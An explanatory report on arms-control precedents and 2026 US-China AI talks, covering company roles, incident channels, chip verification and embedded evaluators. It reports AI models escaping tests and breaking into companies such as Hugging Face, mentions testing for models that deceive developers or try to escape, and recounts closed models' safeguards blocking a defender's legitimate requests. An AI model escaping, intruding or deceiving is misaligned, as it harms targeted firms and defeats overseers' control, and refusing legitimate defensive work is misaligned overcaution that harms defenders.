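The chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a 218-page compromise text in 2001. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it, even with changes (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). An official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* said that no other country at the talks opposed the protocol. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and member states suspended their conference, the Acronym Institute reported.

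Mahley mainly argued that the CWC was the wrong model. Only a limited number of plants make the precursors of chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognizable, so inspectors can visit all of them regularly. An undeclared plant would look suspicious. By contrast, he estimated that the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of potentially relevant biological facilities. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. He concluded that the visits would risk exposing business secrets and defense research, with almost no chance of catching a violator.

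### Industry's influence and the government's own reasons

Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he called the decision an assessment by all the agencies of the US government. His speech nevertheless repeated several of PhRMA's arguments about business secrets and false accusations. He also told reporters that challenge inspections, the only kind PhRMA accepted, were not among the main American difficulties.

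Still, the government had strong reasons of its own. The United States had the largest declared biodefense research program, and inspections could have exposed it. Many Pentagon officials thought that nobody could verify the BWC, and in 1991 Washington had already blocked a proposal to negotiate on verification. It also objected to other countries' attempts to use the protocol to weaken export controls.

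The change of president may have mattered more than the drug companies did. Elisa Harris, who coordinated biological weapons policy for President Clinton, wrote that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Harris was defending her own work, and Clinton's officials had also objected to parts of the draft. But the industry's interests had changed little since 2000, so lobbying alone does not explain why the government abandoned the talks in 2001.

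The industry probably influenced the draft protocol more than the final decision to reject it. Its demands helped persuade American negotiators to seek weaker inspections, and the government then rejected the protocol partly because the inspections would find so little. Mahley said even the most intrusive inspections would not have worked. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, disagreed and called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". They criticized the government, which had to decide how much commercial risk to accept for the sake of security.

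Politics also seems to have mattered a great deal. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research center at Uppsala University in Sweden, scored arms-control agreements on the strength of their verification. The BWC scored about 19, compared with almost 59 for START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons. The center found that in unusual cases such as the BWC, the politics of the negotiations explained the score better than the danger of the weapons did.

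*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites drug companies' lobbying against the protocol as a reason to protect trade secrets during any data center inspections. The advice is sensible, but the history does not show that better protection of trade secrets would have saved the protocol. An AI agreement could satisfy every company and still fail if defense officials feared that inspectors would learn about military systems.

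### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several researchers have proposed the chemical treaty as a model for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it because the OPCW monitors materials and plants with legitimate uses, even where production is easy to hide. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, compared inspection rules in 33 arms-control treaties. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as treaties between two states did. For a future AI treaty, the paper proposes a new organization modeled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry.

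Frontier AI shares the features of the chemical industry that made the Chemical Weapons Convention workable. A small number of companies do most of the development, in large buildings that use a great deal of power. By Mahley's test, that makes frontier AI easier to inspect than biology, at least while training the best models requires so many chips. An inspectorate could handle five developers and their cloud suppliers, whereas it would be overwhelmed by tens of thousands of biology laboratories.

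Trade secrets make inspecting AI more like inspecting biotechnology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the computing power behind AI between missile silos, which are easy to see and to tell apart from civilian buildings, and biotechnology, which is hard to see and to tell apart from civilian work. A data center is visible, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the military. An inspector checking whether a training run was too large might also learn how a company trains its models, which is some of its most valuable knowledge.

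Daley describes a feedback loop that fits the biological talks well. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict what inspectors can see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which opponents use to demand more intrusive inspections or to reject the agreement. He thinks developers, chip makers and governments should test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden. The chemical industry's trial inspections are a good precedent.

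A more basic difference is that software is easy to copy. If someone steals a ton of thiodiglycol, the records no longer match the stock, and the thief still has only one ton. A thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place and can make as many further copies as he likes. Accounting for quantities, the core of a chemical inspection, would therefore do little to control finished models. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have emphasized hardware for this reason, but expects hardware controls to be insufficient because of open models and more efficient methods.

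AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical treaty's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI's abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Members first added chemicals to the treaty's schedules in 2019, after attackers in England had used a Novichok nerve agent. A computing power threshold in an AI agreement could be out of date within a year or two. The treaty offers a partial solution, because its ban covers all toxic chemicals used as weapons, while the schedules mainly determine what companies must report and inspectors may check. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad, stable ban with technical thresholds that experts revise often.

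AI inspectors would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the OPCW and its nuclear counterpart earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year. Senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to judge whether a system's abilities are dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned substance. An AI inspectorate would probably have to borrow staff from the companies or pay far more than other international bodies do.

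The chemical and AI industries differ most in their commercial interests. Chemical makers could support the Chemical Weapons Convention because it banned a product they did not sell and required only reports and occasional inspections from them. A limit on training more capable models would restrict the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. The chemical industry's support in 1997 is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would accept a binding slowdown, even though several of their leaders have called for one.

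The comparison works much better for an agreement against particular uses of AI, such as helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Developers earn very little from such uses and would suffer badly if their models contributed to an attack. Similarly, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think AI is too widely available for a complete ban on military applications but see a chance to prohibit some uses. They also point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that even the CWC has had violators. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons after joining the treaty. Routine visits to commercial plants could hardly have prevented this, because the government itself committed the crime.

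The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already has much of the expertise that a risk-reduction agreement would need. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI could make it easier to design harmful chemicals, and it wants AI companies to work with it. But Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco disclose its safety tests. It can inspect a chemical plant in Texas because the United States joined a treaty that covers such plants and passed a law to carry it out, but it has no comparable authority over AI developers.

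## The US-China talks on AI

The United States and China, home to most of the world's leading AI developers, have held talks on AI since 2024 but have no AI treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The talks have moved from nuclear weapons, which governments own, to powerful models and the incidents they cause, which mostly involve companies. By early December 2026 neither government had publicly promised the other anything specific about how its companies would behave.

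| Date | Meeting | Announced result | What it would need from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | Officials in Geneva | None beyond an exchange of views | Nothing |
| November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing directly |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A government dialogue on AI | Control over who can use powerful models, by the American account |
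| September 20, 2026 | Bessent and He in New York | First AI dialogue within the trade talks | Information about incidents |
| September 23–25, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for AI incidents and another round of talks | Information about incidents |
| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Nothing directly |

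### Nuclear weapons in 2024

The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, traces that statement to the Geneva talks.

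The statement required little of the United States, which had already adopted the same policy in 2022. It also left out the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders. If a company's model wrongly detected incoming missiles, a human who believed the warning would still be making the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed ways to assess the risks, and to bring in other nuclear powers such as Russia, Britain and France.

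### The return to talks in Beijing

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had announced its Mythos model a month earlier. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as evidence that managing AI had become a global problem. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue but gave no details of what it would cover.

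Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would draw up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Such a protocol would depend on companies, because developers decide who can use a model and how well to protect its weights. Neither government appears to have published a protocol.

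The protocol would also affect the two countries' industries very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic could meet much of it by screening customers and securing their weights. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so even the groups that worry Bessent can download the models. To keep their best models from criminals, these developers would have to stop publishing them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University seems to have anticipated a request to do so. As aisafetychina reports, she warned that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security threats.

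### The September talks

Bessent expected the dialogue to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about eighteen. On September 20 he met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry described the AI discussion as the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would continue through that mechanism.

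Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages, because Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents and meet regularly. But they also negotiate tariffs and farm purchases, so a dispute over soybeans could delay work on AI safety. Neither man runs the agencies that test models, and a channel for technical warnings will need people who understand the warnings.

In New York, the United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Bessent (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The officials also discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

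Another American idea was that AI labs on both sides should "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks linked to AI. This has some practical appeal, because companies often learn of an attack before their governments do, and neither country would have to pass a law or admit foreign inspectors. But the commitment would be voluntary, and companies in rival countries would have even less reason to trust each other than American developers do. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. A company that suspects a rival of copying its work will hesitate to tell that rival how attackers got past its defenses.

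Self-policing also works poorly for open-weight models. OpenAI can see how a customer uses ChatGPT and close the account, but a developer that has published its model's weights usually cannot see how people use the model on their own computers, so it may have nothing to report.

Trump and Xi approved the incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next round of the dialogue is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Neither passage mentions companies. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to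 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The channel is a useful confidence-building measure. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Sun's center at Tsinghua, had warned in May that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. The summer's break-ins made that danger more concrete. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, Beijing would have to work out whether the US government had ordered the break-in. A quick message from Washington could help, but only if the developer had noticed the escape and told the government.

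Bessent wanted the channel to let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But two months after the summit, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The lack of a threshold for alerts is a particular problem when companies hold the information, because each would have to guess which incidents its government wanted to hear about.

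### AI executives at the Security Council

On September 23, the day Xi arrived in the United States, several AI executives addressed the UN Security Council in New York. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI described AI as a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules.

As in his essay, Amodei wanted governments to begin with something easy, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed its second training pause. Roytburg points out that Altman's statement undercuts the usual claim that companies cannot escape the race.

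The two governments agreed to an incident channel within days, before they had any system for verifying commitments. This reverses the last two steps of Amodei's sequence. The reversal is probably sensible, because a warning can be useful even if nobody can check whether the sender always gives one, while a promise to limit training is worth little without verification.

Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, by contrast, argued to the Council that open models make companies safer and that the greater risk is control of AI by a few companies and countries. OpenAI's escaped models had broken into Hugging Face in July. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team turned to an open-weight model from China.

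Delangue's experience is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, since a request to analyze an attack can look like a request to carry one out. It is weaker evidence that the most capable models should be open. Closed developers could give vetted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos, although a company under attack may not have time to apply. Attackers can also download an open model and remove its safeguards. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness because Hugging Face hosts open models, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in rules that are easiest for closed developers to meet.

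Some governments at the session shared his concern about concentration. Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI and avoid depending on a few American companies.

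The executives spoke as guests, under rules that let the Council invite anyone it believes can provide useful information. Jack Clark of Anthropic had addressed its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Guests cannot vote or propose resolutions. The United States and China can each veto a resolution. The executives also could not commit their government to anything. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

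The Council could still affect companies if its permanent members agreed. In 2004, the Council required every state to adopt laws to keep non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to stop AI developers from knowingly helping people build such weapons. This approach would suit Amodei's first step much better than it would suit a limit on self-improving AI, because almost every government already opposes biological weapons.

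### The November meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of AI. He added that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange about pre-release testing would concern the companies much more directly, because their staff know the most about how to test their models.

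Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the main result as Bessent described it the next day. He first said that humans should "always be involved" in any military decision that AI makes, but then described a narrower rule that no major military operation should start without a human. Under the narrower rule, a general could order an attack and leave autonomous weapons to choose the targets.

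That gap matters to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons, because the broader rule would forbid much of what Anthropic had refused to allow, while the narrower one might not. Beijing does not appear to have published its own account of the agreement. By November 28, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

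The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported that the leaders had also agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not list them. Trump said he and Xi had not discussed a specific definition of superintelligence. Neither government appears to have said that the formal dialogue round promised for November took place, or to have announced any promise about companies. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

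### What Washington can promise

Chinese state television has demanded that American rules bind American firms first. Beijing can use this demand to delay its own commitments, but the American system has a real weakness, since the federal testing framework is voluntary and unpublished.

Trump made the problem worse on September 24, when he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. The department can prosecute crimes after they happen, but it has no power to approve models before release. It could even take AI companies to court for agreeing among themselves to slow down.

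Chinese officials may also suspect that the US government has more control over its companies than American law suggests. In 2026 the administration blacklisted Anthropic and reportedly used export controls to take two of its models off the market. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from this that the US government restrains companies when it wants to. If the government then failed to report an incident because a developer had not told it about the incident, they might assume that it had deliberately withheld the report.

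Foreign governments have other ways to learn what American AI companies are doing. OpenAI publicly disclosed its July break-ins, employees sign petitions, state laws require companies to publish safety plans, and lawsuits bring out further documents. These sources are incomplete, but they would make it risky for the US government to hide a serious incident for long.

### Beijing's control over its companies

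China also relies on competing companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, but the state can restrain them more easily. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was to begin. The following April they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market position. A government with this power could probably halt a training run without a new law.

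China's assessment and registration rules for generative AI are less suited to a risk-reduction agreement. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. Under a 2024 technical standard, each developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Reviewers then check a sample of the model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The standard covers 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and violations of privacy.

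Such tests can catch a chatbot that gives forbidden answers, but they would not reveal whether a model could escape from a test environment or speed up the training of its successor. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a model used only for internal research can fall outside them, and may also fall outside the EU's AI Act. The Chinese companies' 2024 pledge covers some of the dangers the tests miss, but no law enforces it.

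A Chinese promise would be easier to carry out than an American one, but harder to check. Chinese newspapers and courts rarely expose what the government wants to keep secret, and an employee who leaked evidence of a violation would face severe punishment. If the Chinese government secretly allowed one developer to keep working during a pause, the United States would depend heavily on its own intelligence agencies to find out.

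Both governments would find it hard to restrict open-weight releases. Beijing could stop a developer from publishing its next model, but it has diplomatic reasons not to. Through its new organization, China has offered to share AI with developing countries, which would see a ban on open models as a broken promise. Washington would face opposition from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

### Chips and the American lead

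The United States already slows Chinese AI development without Beijing's consent by restricting sales of advanced chips. Roytburg reports that loosening these controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. They now also cover chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

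Chip controls make China less likely to agree to limit the pace of AI development. If both countries slowed down while the controls remained, China would face two limits, and the American lead might become permanent. Washington could offer more chips in return for restraint, but those chips would help Chinese developers catch up if the agreement failed. Bessent has shown no interest in such a trade. He told CNBC after the summit that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

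The controls may also be losing some of their bargaining value. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under license, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while the country tries to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, Washington still has time to bargain with the controls, but an offer of H200s will be worth less as Chinese chips improve.

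American companies allege that Chinese developers distill American models. If so, China benefits from American training runs despite the chip controls, and a slowdown by OpenAI or Anthropic would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have no better model to copy. This would give the United States some room to pause alone. It would also give Chinese developers less reason to welcome an American pause, at least if much of their progress depends on copying.

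### How much an agreement could achieve

Bessent claims China would not pause AI development. He could be right, but neither government has publicly tested the claim with a specific offer. Trump has said he does not want to slow down either, so a Chinese refusal would not be the only obstacle. The claim is also too broad to settle what American companies should do. China might reject a six-month halt to all training and still agree not to let AI systems improve themselves without human supervision.

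Official Chinese statements are compatible with an agreement of this kind but do not promise one. Before the May summit, Ambassador Xie Feng proposed a "race to the top" on safety. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). However, a government that supports human control in general can still object to any specific limit on its companies.

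Chinese experts mostly want narrower agreements. Xiao calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on hypothetical AI crises, and shared definitions. Cai would include exchanges on incident reports and testing methods, provided they are reciprocal. She says China would not accept assessment or compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. Sun would also discuss terrorist misuse of AI and loss of control over AI agents. These scholars do not speak for the Chinese government, although aisafetychina thinks such views help shape the domestic debate.

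Views differ more on who should take part. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to lead the world toward effective rules. Cai wants developing countries included and warns against a closed club of technological powers. A deal between two governments would be quicker to negotiate and would cover most frontier developers. But other countries could host developers that wanted to avoid it, so those countries would eventually have to join.

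American think tanks differ about where to start. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, wants the two governments to consider limiting the speed of AI development. Brookings argues for technical exchange before any limits. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a Brookings discussion in October on how to make the official dialogue practical. Brookings has held unofficial talks on AI and security with Xiao and Sun's center since 2019, so it has some experience of what Chinese specialists are willing to discuss.

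The argument for technical exchange is that governments cannot agree on a limit until they can measure what they are limiting. Even OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on how to measure AI progress. If American and Chinese testers ran the same evaluation on their own models and compared the results, they would learn whether they defined dangerous abilities the same way. Neither country would have to slow its AI development or reveal its models' weights to do this.

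Sharing tests could be difficult because the NSA's are classified, and a detailed test for hacking ability could help the other side train a model that is better at hacking. Testers could begin by sharing methods for detecting whether a model deceives its developers or tries to escape, which would give a military rival less of an advantage.

Technical exchange also takes time. The two governments held their first AI discussion four months after agreeing to a dialogue. Two months after approving an incident channel, they still had not announced who would run it. If recursive self-improvement is many years away, they have time to compare tests before discussing limits. If it could arrive in 2027 or 2028, they would do better to discuss both at once, even though the early talks about limits would rely on poor measurements.

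## Proposals for company roles in agreements between governments

Companies usually learn of AI incidents before governments do, so an incident channel between Washington and Beijing will depend on them. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on this kind of problem in 2023. Its proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list 23 authors, ten of whom worked for AI companies.

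### What the workshop proposed

Cold War confidence-building measures mostly concerned things governments controlled, such as troop movements and military exercises. The workshop's participants argued that AI labs would have to take part in the new measures because private organizations develop most large general-purpose models. They added that diplomats who do not know what companies at home can build may struggle to reassure another country.

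| Measure | Purpose | Use since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Find out who or what caused an alarming event | The US and China approved an AI incident channel in 2026 |
| Incident sharing | Warn others about failures and misuse | State and EU laws require some reports to regulators |
| System cards | Describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Leading developers publish them |
| Content labels | Show that AI made an image or recording | Companies promised them to the White House |
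| Joint testing | Search together for dangerous abilities | American and British institutes tested a model together in 2024 |
| Tabletop exercises | Rehearse a crisis | No official US-China exercise on AI incidents is publicly known |
| Shared evaluations | Let developers use the same safety tests | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |

The proceedings describe weaknesses in these measures. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 the Chinese military refused a call from the US defense secretary about a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Compressing an image can remove some AI watermarks. Outsiders often cannot check a system card because it describes a version of the model that they cannot use, and a rival state might exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

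Joint testing has gone furthest between allies. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and how well its safeguards worked. But Anthropic had to consent, and two years later it declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

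Testing with a rival country would also raise legal problems. American arms export rules restrict what companies can tell foreigners about certain weapons technology, even during a safety test. Many labs avoid the problem by testing their models only with information the rules do not cover. These tests leave out some of the most dangerous knowledge, which companies can share only with the government's authorization. The workshop recommended starting with public information that is hard to find, since sharing it carries less risk.

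### Four roles for a company

A company can advise its government's negotiators, support a text alongside governments, exchange warnings with foreign companies or accept inspections. These roles place very different duties on it.

| Role | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical adviser | Only the governments | Officials and other experts can challenge the advice | The government can drop the adviser |
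| Joint supporter of a text | Companies and governments, but not by law | Usually no inspector | Public criticism |
| Partner in an information channel | Member companies, under the channel's rules | Other members or a trusted third party | Exclusion from the channel |
| Inspected party | Governments by the agreement, companies by an implementing law | Inspectors, with the home government's help | Penalties at home and a dispute between governments |

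Advising is the easiest role to arrange, and chemical companies did it for almost two decades before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) recommend bringing more industry and technical experts into unofficial US-China dialogues. They expect these experts to identify technical problems and solutions that diplomats would miss.

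Companies involved in these agreements could end up writing their own rules. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that companies already have considerable influence over national policy through standards bodies, testimony to lawmakers and staff who move between industry and government. Governments can limit this danger by consulting competing companies and independent scientists, publishing the advisers' financial interests and having officials do the drafting. Excluding companies altogether would probably be worse, since officials could then write limits that nobody knows how to measure.

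Companies can support a text alongside governments, as they did with the Christchurch Call. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist and violent extremist content online. Some of the commitments apply to governments, some to companies, and some to both. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon supported it from the start. The US government declined to join at first, citing free speech, and joined in 2021.

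American companies backed an international text two years before the US government did. Similarly, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, but the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' commitments. A joint text can thus keep a country's industry involved even when its government does not join.

The Call also led the companies to turn an existing industry forum into an independent organization with procedures for responding to attacks. If a killer streams an attack, one platform can share digital fingerprints of the video so that others can block copies. This works without inspectors because sharing fingerprints is cheap and the platforms do not want the videos. A similar text could commit AI developers to prevent their models from helping with biological weapons, but it would be a weak way to limit training, because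 companies have strong reasons to continue it.

Britain may soon offer a setting for such an agreement. *USA*, a parliamentary question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), describes the British government's plans to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20. The prime minister has also called for an international agreement on four "guardrails".

An information channel would let companies in different countries warn each other directly, as the US Treasury proposed in September. The workshop suggested borrowing methods from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, anonymized data and a trusted third party that collects reports. The third party could describe an attack without revealing which company was attacked. But Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so an American developer would have to assume that the Chinese government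 could read anything it sent to a Chinese company. The channel would therefore suit warnings about criminals and escaped models, but not details of unfixed weaknesses.

Inspection is the most demanding of the four roles and the only one that could make a limit on training dependable. It also requires the most from governments, because they have to agree on the rules, pass laws and give inspectors a right of entry.

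Other businesses could strengthen all four roles. In the RAND study *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used interviews, a literature review and five tabletop exercises to identify what business and civil society can do about AI risks under existing law. They want developers and cloud companies to have separate risk teams and clear routes for reporting problems to senior staff. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. An insurer could then raise the premiums of a company that broke a voluntary promise, adding a penalty that the promise itself lacks.

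Cibralic and colleagues would ask less of small companies that use AI: a named executive in charge, a list of their AI systems, a basic sorting of risks and a way for humans to override important decisions. The same approach could keep an international agreement from burdening every start-up. The third role they give business and civil society is to help workers and communities through economic change. This has less to do with agreements between governments, though a government that the public trusts may find it easier to keep an unpopular promise.

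### Checks on data centers and chips

A satellite image of a data center does not show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what AI developers report about their training runs. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they were processing. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would check whether the declared runs could have produced those fingerprints. Governments would also track the sale of advanced chips, so that a company could not assemble a secret data center.

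Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a developer uses 1% of its chips for a secret training run, inspectors who pick *n* chips at random have about a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of catching it. With 230 chips, that chance is 90%, whether the data center holds 100,000 chips or a million. In the earlier example of five firms deciding whether to pause, the penalty had to exceed 50 to make cheating unprofitable when the chance of detection was 10%. With a 90% chance, a penalty of about 5.6 would be enough.

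This calculation assumes that the inspectors know about all the chips and that the fingerprints are reliable. A determined cheat would use unlisted chips, which sampling from the list would not find. Nvidia would therefore have to report its sales, and TSMC might have to report how many chips it made. Chip designers would also have to build in the recording feature or add it through a software update.

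Cloud companies would have to take part too. An inspector who wanted to check OpenAI's training runs might have to enter a data center that OpenAI rents from Oracle, where other customers also keep confidential data. The law implementing the agreement would need to override the confidentiality clauses in those customers' contracts. Alternatively, cloud companies could report any customer that used a very large group of chips together for several months. That would reveal less about the model, but Google and Amazon train models themselves and would be reporting on their own work.

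Governments might also distrust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and "backdoor" features in one of its chips, and Nvidia denied that the chip had them. China would be unlikely to accept an American recording device inside its data centers unless its own engineers could examine the design, and the United States would want the same right to examine Chinese chips. Developing equipment that both sides trust could take years, which is a good reason to begin before they agree on a limit.

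### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

People working inside a company might reveal whether it had ignored a warning or tested a model carelessly, which chip records would not show. In a September essay quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Amodei called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to verify safety commitments and report incidents, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic and other companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

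In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require certain redactions in their reports. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

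METR published its first major assessment under this access on November 5, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. METR spent about eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

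A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would need measurements like these, but METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. If an agreement had capped progress at double the earlier rate, even evaluators inside Anthropic could not have said with confidence whether it was complying.

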